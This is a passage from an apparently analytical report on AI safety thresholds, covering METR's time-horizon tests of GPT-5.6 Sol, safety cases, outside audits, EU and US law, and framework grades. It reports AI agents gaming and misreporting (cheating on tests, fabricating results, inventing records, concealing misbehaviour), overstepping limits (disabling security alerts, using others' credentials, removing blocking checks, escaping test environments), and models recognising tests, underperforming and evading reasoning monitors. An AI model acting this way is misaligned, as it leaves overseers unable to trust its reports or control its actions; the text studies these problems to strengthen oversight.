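With 10,000 tasks and monitors that catch 90% of attempts, the limit is about one attempt in 3,000 tasks. If the monitors catch only 10%, it is about one in 330, and if they catch none, the clean record is no evidence that attempts are rare. Under a pass mark of "no flagged incidents in 10,000 tasks", the model would pass in all three cases.

A safety case for the GPT-4o update might have revealed the missing test, but only if its writer had thought to claim that the update followed the Model Spec's guidance on sycophancy, then looked for evidence and found none. The format also doesn't specify any result that would make a case fail. A skilled writer can make a weak argument sound better, and reviewers may want to believe it. Anthropic's Risk Reports have the same weakness. OpenAI's guidelines partly address it by including some numerical limits in the argument, such as the values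 for test recognition that block deployment.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it bases decisions about training and release on much more than scores from fixed tests. It also watches how models behave during training and internal work. In one case, a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. OpenAI also uses other AI agents as auditors that repeatedly change a task to find out when a model misbehaves. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records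 without telling the user.

An auditor can follow up on something that seems odd, which makes the audit closer to the GPT-4o testers' work than to a fixed test. OpenAI then turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models. If it does this consistently, a vague concern about one release can become a measured indicator for the next.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could judge the GPT-4o update more easily than GPT-6.1 Astra because millions of people could use it. They could see for themselves that the model was sycophantic, but using it couldn't confirm OpenAI's explanation of how the update passed its review. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release it on schedule, but they can't test how deceptive it was or whether a slightly better model would have passed.

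OpenAI could close part of this gap without releasing the model. Its system cards for GPT-6.2, a later version, describe tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, mislead users about obstacles or exceed their permissions. These behaviours are similar to the faults Jain described. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, readers could compare a model that fell short of the bar for release with one that met it, and estimate where the bar was.

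The company also promises to investigate failures of its safeguards even if they caused no harm, and to disclose them where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI has published reports of embarrassing incidents through this procedure, but it still decides which ones to publish.

Four outside organisations began assessments under agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November. ITPro reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. A review of this kind might have caught the missing test for sycophancy. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo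 may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms are better than the veto Anthropic held over METR's review.

Outside evaluators have less access than Altman promised in September, when he said they would get the same access as employees. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

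These restrictions would matter in a case like GPT-4o. Employees gave the warning based on an impression they couldn't support with numbers, and an outsider would most likely have learned of it from a conversation or an internal message. The first assessments also focus on training and internal use, so they may not cover the final decision to release a model.

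## When the model's own conduct distorts the score: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Users in OpenAI's trial liked the more sycophantic GPT-4o, so their ratings hid the sycophancy. A model's behavior during a test can also distort its score. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

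### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model is usually several times faster. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure and found a horizon of around 50 minutes for the leading models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

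METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and text.
3. Software scores the results. METR flags suspicious runs, partly with the help of language models, and several people review them and settle the scores.
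4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the model's chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. To get the 80% horizon, METR (2026) multiplies h by (1/4)^(1/β). If the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.8 hours when β is 1 and about 42 minutes when β is 0.5. A model with a long 50% horizon may therefore be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

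The curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers are a small, biased sample. A rule could still use the horizon to compare models, but an hour on these tasks is not equivalent to an hour of ordinary work. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most jobs.

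The measure is least precise for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged set take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and just five take 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR therefore treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

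### Three estimates from the same runs

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the expected answers. METR adds that prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that, in its own system card, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and of fabricated research results.

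METR normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure. It also calculated the horizon with those runs discarded and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table applies an invented rule that requires a developer to add safeguards if the horizon is above 24 hours.

| How METR scores cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Extra safeguards under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
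| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model and its runs are the same in every row, so whether the developer has to act depends on how the runs are scored.

The intervals don't include the uncertainty about how to score cheating. To calculate them, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its tasks and the model's attempts, then refits the curve. This accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but the scoring stays the same each time. The treatment of cheating changed Sol's horizon more than twentyfold. By comparison, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, recent models' horizons changed by up to 20%.

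The shape of the curve helps explain such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts only 16-hour tasks and succeeds in a share p of its runs. Rearranging the formula gives

h = 16 × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the model solves the task honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 40% and fails in 20%. If cheating counts as failure, p is 40% and the horizon is about 7 hours. If METR discards the runs with cheating, p is two-thirds and the horizon is 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, p is 80% and the horizon is 256 hours. These inputs are invented, and the real calculation uses tasks of every length, but the spread is similar to Sol's.

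The gap was smaller for an earlier model. Smith's AI-generated news article *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that METR estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at 5.7 hours with its usual scoring and 13 hours if exploits counted. Both are below 24 hours, so the choice of scoring would not have mattered under the invented rule.

### Choosing the scoring before the test

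If cheating counts as failure, the horizon reflects how often Sol solved tasks in the intended way. This may understate what Sol can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Google allowed for that possibility when it counted two of Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts as solved tasks. Counting all cheating as success credits Sol with tasks it may not have been able to solve. Discarding the runs with cheating biases the sample if a model cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. It also left METR without data on several informative long tasks.

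METR's usual scoring has another drawback when used in a release rule. Each time a model cheats on a task it could have solved, its measured time horizon falls, so the rule may require fewer safeguards, even though willingness to get around restrictions is itself a reason for caution.

A developer should therefore decide before the test what counts as cheating, who reviews the suspicious runs and how to score them. Otherwise a company with a launch date could look at all three results, pick 11.3 hours and truthfully defend it as METR's standard method. Setting the method in advance prevents that choice, although it doesn't make the measurement more accurate.

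The developer should also calculate the horizon twice, once counting cheating as failure and once as success. If the results fall on different sides of the threshold, the model belongs in the tolerance band, and named people should be able to require more tests or make a precautionary designation. Under the invented rule, Sol would need this treatment even without the dispute over scoring, because its interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the 24-hour threshold.

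### What METR concluded about Sol

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

This is plausible, since full automation of AI research is a much higher bar than a 24-hour horizon, but the evidence is weaker than METR would normally have. A long-term trend can't rule out a sudden jump, which is something a pre-release test should detect. The other scores came from the developer, and cheating could have affected them too. METR had a firmer basis for its earlier judgment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon it put between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under six hours,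 so METR could call the model low-risk without an exact figure.

METR took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had detected misconduct by Sol during internal use, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and had told METR about it. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It warned that it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to evade detection. This reading is reasonable but hard to turn into a threshold, since a fall in detected misconduct could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misconduct better.

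OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR didn't change its conclusions because of their review, but it cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Three ways a model can mislead its testers

Cheating that testers don't notice raises a capability score. The developer then thinks the model is more capable than it is, and may add needless safeguards or delay the release. When a good score counts in favour of release, as with xAI's limit on MASK, unnoticed cheating could instead lead the developer to add too few safeguards or release the model too early.

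Underperformance lowers a model's capability score, which makes release with too few safeguards more likely. In the 16-hour example, a model that could solve 60% of its runs would have a horizon of 36 hours, above the invented threshold. If it deliberately failed a quarter of the runs it could have solved, its success rate would fall to 45% and its horizon to about 11 hours, so the developer would not have to add safeguards.

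A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. This pushes towards release too, but it affects tests of honesty and restraint more than tests of skill. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, then

measured misconduct = (1 − share of tests recognised) × true misconduct

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations and a rule allows 1%. If it recognises 20% of tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate is 4%, and the model still fails. It passes only if it recognises at least 80% of them. A developer that knew this share could correct for it, but a model may recognise a test without showing it, and the tests that most tempt it to misbehave may be the easiest to recognise.

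### Evidence that models recognise tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. By the formula above, if the model always behaved well when it recognised a test, tests at the end of that run would have missed about a fifth of its misconduct. The tenfold increase is more worrying than the final level because it suggests that ordinary training progress can make the same tests less informative.

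Later models show the same tendency. METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, because "more signs" doesn't establish how often a model recognises tests. But he is right that testers can't count the cases where a model recognises a test without showing it.

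Recognition alone doesn't make a score wrong, since a model may know that it is in a test and still behave as usual. To find out whether recognition changes its behaviour, testers would have to compare runs where it recognises the test with runs where it doesn't, or make the same scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves differently.

Testers had told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, and the evidence that models do so without being told is weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did slightly worse than earlier models on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz wondered whether they were underperforming on purpose. He explained that he was more worried about underperformance in general than about these scores. A small drop could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of deliberate failure.

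### When the test is faulty

Flaws in a benchmark can also make a score misleading, even when the model has done nothing wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers long used to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

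The percentages imply a set of 500 problems, at least 82 of them faulty. OpenAI audited the ones that models struggled with, so the rest probably contain fewer errors. Even if all the others were sound, a model that solved every problem correctly could lose about 16 percentage points. If a rule required safeguards at a score of 90%, such a model might never trigger it.

Prior exposure to the problems has the opposite effect. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct answers, so its score may overstate its skill. These errors don't simply cancel out, because they affect different models by different amounts. Neither error is evidence of a model's intentions, so testers need to check the task before they conclude that a model cheated or underperformed on purpose.

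### Remedies and their limits

Testers can write clearer instructions and fix the known flaws that make cheating possible, but a stronger model may find flaws they missed.

Developers can also train models not to cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on a test by the startup Gray Swan of how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evidently, a more capable model doesn't have to cheat often. But in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning, so its rate might be low partly because it hid its cheating or recognized the scenarios. METR had warned in June that such a result would be hard to interpret.

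Reading a model's reasoning is another check. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning and praised OpenAI for not training the model against it. But the check is less useful for GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over what it writes.

METR has also turned to longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results of METR's November tests and acknowledge that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can't exploit a scoring program when a person grades the work, although it might still learn to impress the grader.

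Human grades are less precise than numerical scores, which makes it harder to set a threshold and a safety margin on them. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The tests are also small. METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5 before release, and did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

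Evidence from ordinary work avoids some of these problems, because the tasks are real and the model has less reason to suspect a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on internal work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to forecast what a model will accomplish in a company, but a weaker reason to relax a safety threshold. Messy instructions and missing context can make a model fail at work without making it less capable of a well-defined attack.

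Outsiders also need a company's permission to see such data. METR had extensive inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions relied on the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

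## What the law requires of thresholds, and how outside assessors grade them

METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence only because Anthropic gave it access, but a regulator doesn't need a developer's permission to act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI developers, test their models and fine them. California can fine a large developer for breaking rules the developer itself has published. Developers still choose the threshold in both places.

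### Tiers and margins in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which for now means models trained with more than 10^25 operations (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out one way to meet these duties in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, according to the drafters' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

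A signatory must divide each main risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable" and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model", so that a company doesn't run out of tiers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tier above Critical, which Astra reached in cybersecurity, so a signatory using that framework would now have to define one. It would also have to describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

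The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets round them, switches them off or subverts them.

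The signatory sets the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate" for the risk. The invented hacking test used earlier shows how much this leaves open. Danger began at a score of 50%, and subtracting 8 points for expected progress and 8 for chance gave an alert threshold of 34%. If the developer's past tests had understated its models by 6 points on average, the second item in the list would justify subtracting those as well:

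50 − 8 − 8 − 6 = 28%

Another signatory could assume no progress and no past error, and act at 42%. Both signatories would have a margin, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, would have to decide whether 42% was appropriate. Neither figure covers the third item. A developer that relies on a filter to block 99% of dangerous requests would also have to consider whether the risk would still be acceptable if the filter blocked only 90%.

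The chapter requires capability tiers to be measurable, but a signatory may express its estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". This is narrower than the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which describes a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not found them acceptable, or expects that it soon won't, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again. A company that has dropped its own pledge to pause can therefore take on a similar duty by signing, although it still decides which risks are acceptable.

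The company must give its reasons to the AI Office in a report before the model goes on the market. The report covers the details of the margin, the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office could check these for some of the problems METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, though five samples would easily miss rare cheating.

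### How a signatory may change its rules

A signatory can rewrite its framework without asking the AI Office for permission. It does not have to keep or publish any particular number from the old version, but it must attach a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. It must also send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days. While its model is on the market, it must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved another company's similar model.

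The changelog addresses a weakness in several of the earlier cases. Google, for example, can change its alert thresholds without announcing it. If those thresholds were part of a framework under the Code, Google would have to explain the change, at least to the AI Office. The procedure does not forbid looser thresholds, but the updated framework must still be "at least state-of-the-art", and the signatory must still justify its claim that the risks are acceptable.

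Siméon Campos argues in *The EU Code of Practice* that the Code's structure makes its rules harder to game. Each detailed commitment serves a general one, to keep risk acceptable, so a company can't comply just by improving one score. This is an advantage over xAI's old limit on MASK, but it depends on the regulator being willing to tell a company that its risk is too high even when its paperwork is complete.

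Developers can produce complete paperwork without much difficulty. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, with example wording that any developer can copy. METR warns that the template may not fully comply and doesn't believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's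 *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This later deadline would cover Claude Opus 4 and the original Grok 4.

So far, the Commission has asked developers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A developer can be fined for a false or incomplete answer, and the office can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

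On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

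Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the inquiry in October as a first test of the rules, but it is unclear whether they apply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some specialists think it doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This matters for thresholds because signatories promise to assess risk during development and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began, but the Commission may have less power to enforce that part of the promise.

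The Commission seems not to have fined a developer or found a breach of the safety duties by late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reviewed recent enforcement. The reported questions don't concern the size of any developer's safety margin or whether its tiers are measurable. The requirements on margins and tiers are in force, but no public decision yet shows what they mean in practice.

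### California's fines and Illinois's audits

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally, and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

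Under this law, anyone can read a company's promise and compare it with what the company did. But a company that promises less is less likely to break its promise. xAI set a limit of one lie in two questions, and Grok Code Fast 1 lied on 72%, so someone could clearly accuse xAI of exceeding its limit. It would be much harder to show that a company broke a promise to release only models whose risks it considered acceptable.

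Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. Auditors can see records that the public can't, which helps when a company has kept its test results or reasoning private. How much an audit strengthens a threshold depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can confirm that the company ran a test, that the right people signed the decision, and that a result of 72% exceeds a limit of 50%, but can't object that 50% was a bad limit. If the threshold is "sufficient uplift", there is even less to check, because almost any signed decision will comply with it.

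### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which tries to measure how much companies had promised. It grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. A criterion scores 0% if the company doesn't mention it and 100% if the company fulfils it to the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

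The researchers also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best answer to every criterion:

peer ceiling = sum over criteria of (weight × highest score any company received)

The result is 54%, three times the median. The researchers think this suggests companies could promise much more, since at least one company has already promised each part. That is plausible for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. It is less convincing for measuring risk, where the ceiling was only 39%. The researchers also point out that 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, and that a company with weaker models may find it easy to make an ambitious promise it won't soon have to keep.

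The researchers score a company's indicators and safeguards separately, and also grade whether the company has shown that the two together keep the risk within its stated tolerance.

| Part of the link | Best score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in words | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | Google DeepMind 25% |
| Capability thresholds in numbers | Not stated | 8 of 12 companies at 10% or less |
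| Security of the model, in words | 90% (G42) | OpenAI 10% |
| Security of the model, as a measurable level | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 at 0% |
| Protection against misuse, in words | 75% (OpenAI) | Meta 10% |
| Protection against misuse, in numbers | 10% or less | No company set a limit such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks |
| Argument that safeguards keep the risk within tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 6 of 12 at 10% or less |
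| Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI) | 8 of 12 at 25% or less |

The numerical half of the rule is weakest for protections, where it is most needed. A company may describe in some detail the model that would worry it, then promise only "sufficient" protections, a standard that no test could show it had missed. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity either, so the argument in the second-to-last row has no definite standard to meet.

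xAI's score shows that numbers alone don't earn much. The version the researchers graded still contained its two numerical release limits, but it received 21% for risk analysis, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 5% for its safeguards, the lowest of the twelve. It had said what score would be too high and very little about what it would do next.

These grades call for some caution. The researchers derived their criteria from the risk framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of its authors also worked on the assessment, so they were grading companies against their own ideal, which they call aspirational. They also helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write its framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check them. More fundamentally, they graded promises, so a company could score well with a threshold that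 is far too high or one that it ignores.

A revised text of the assessment mentions version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, but doesn't grade it. No later edition of the scores seems to have appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest alternative, though it is a separate assessment with a different method. In July, seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The reviewers recommended measurable thresholds to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and asked Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numbers tied to risk. They also wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

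### How much to decide in advance

The SaferAI researchers give a lower score for "we may consider" than for "we will". The argument for this is that a company that decides what to do after seeing the result is under pressure to release, because it has a finished model, a launch date and competitors. If it decides beforehand, employees, regulators and the public can object while a stricter rule is still easy for it to adopt. They can also predict what the company will do, and notice if it does something else. On this view, people should use their judgment mainly when they write the rule, and leave as little as they reasonably can to the moment of decision.

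The researchers concede that flexible language may be pragmatic while nobody knows which practices work, and that auditors could hold a company to account even without firm public promises. They say a framework can be loose if it is meant to help a company learn, but not if it is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. They think current frameworks suit the first purpose better.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, one of the twelve, describes its thresholds in words, which Microsoft defends as a way to stay flexible. This approach is easier to justify than the assessors' scores suggest. A numerical threshold is tied to one test, and tests become saturated, contain errors or turn out to measure the wrong thing. A description of the danger still applies when that happens. Numbers can also be too lenient. Claude Opus 4 stayed within the acceptable range in Anthropic's planning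 trial, but staff still applied stricter safeguards because they couldn't rule out the danger.

Microsoft also checks its own judgment by naming senior executives who own the risks, promising to retest models at least every six months and subjecting the framework to independent internal audit. The SaferAI researchers gave it the highest score of any company for risk ownership (75%) and for internal audit (50%). By adopting these checks, Microsoft in effect concedes that flexible thresholds depend on the judgment of the people who apply them. It still scored just 13% for risk analysis, because its thresholds are verbal and a reader can't tell which test result would stop a release.

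The Opus 4 case supports only discretion to be stricter. Anthropic was stricter than the number required, and it could have done the same under a rule that made the number a limit and allowed staff to tighten it. Justifying discretion to relax a rule requires a case where the score was wrongly alarming, such as when a test was faulty. Such cases exist, but a company that finds a faulty test can correct it, publish the reason and run the test again. This takes longer than waiving the result but is much easier for others to check.

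The Code requires companies to write measurable tiers in advance, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and explain that judgment to a regulator. This gives up some of the predictability the SaferAI researchers want, but it means someone outside the company reads the explanation.

### Whether the law discourages numbers

A number makes a broken promise easy to prove. Once a broken promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer words. The expected cost of a promise is roughly

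expected fine = chance of breaking it × chance that the authority can prove it × size of the fine

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a company has a 20% chance of breaking its limit, and that an authority could prove this 90% of the time if the limit is a number but only 10% of the time if it is a phrase. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $180,000 with a number and $20,000 with a phrase. The difference is too small to influence a company worth hundreds of billions. Under a European fine of 3% on a turnover of $20 billion, the expected fines are $108 million and $12 million, a large enough difference to matter. The Commission would be punishing a breach of the AI Act rather than of the company's own limit, but a missed number would be useful evidence.

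California fines a company for failing to do what it wrote. European law also discourages vagueness, because a signatory whose tiers aren't measurable has already broken a commitment. But a vague tier can get a company into trouble only if the AI Office is prepared to reject it.

Companies' actions fit the worry about liability, but they also fit other explanations. xAI removed its numerical release limits from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, a month before the Commission could impose fines, which is consistent with legal caution. Yet it had kept the same limits in the December 2025 version, which it wrote to comply with the California law. It had also removed other numbers earlier. According to the SaferAI researchers, xAI's draft framework from February 2025 had specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version in August, and by then Grok 4 had exceeded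 the ones for hacking. A company might remove a threshold because its model has exceeded it, whatever the legal risk.

Google DeepMind also removed figures before the fines began. In September 2025, it deleted the tenfold cut in the cost of a cyberattack and an example of AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It gave no clear justification, so we can't tell from the change whether lawyers, scientists or product managers wanted it.

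A company could also respond by writing two documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which the SaferAI researchers found less comprehensive than its scaling policy, and OpenAI published a document about its legal duties in May 2026. If only the compliance document has legal force, a company can keep detailed promises in the other one without risking a fine for breaking them. Lawyers would then have less reason to weaken ambitious voluntary policies, but the most informative thresholds would remain outside the law. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

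Regulators could weaken companies' incentive to replace numerical thresholds with vague phrases. They could fine companies for hiding a test result or failing to respond as promised, rather than for having a model that exceeds a limit, and refuse to accept thresholds that no result could cross. The AI Office can already ask for the tiers and the reasons behind them. Companies would learn more about what "measurable" means from its first public objection to a vague tier than from the Code.

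## Longer records from central banking: money-growth targets and bank capital buffers

AI developers have published such rules only since 2023, and most have already rewritten them. Central banks and bank regulators have used rules of the same form for decades, so their records show more about what happens to an indicator once decisions depend on it.

In the mid-1970s, many central banks began to publish a target range each year for growth in the money supply (cash plus bank deposits), because rapid money growth had accompanied the high inflation of the time. Inflation was the harm they wanted to prevent, and money growth was the indicator.

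### Britain's target ranges

Britain announced its first money-growth target in July 1976, during a currency crisis. It chose a broad measure of money called M3, which it soon narrowed to £M3 by leaving out deposits in foreign currencies. The finance minister, Denis Healey, published the targets largely to placate the financial markets, according to *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) by Hotson, a former Bank of England economist.

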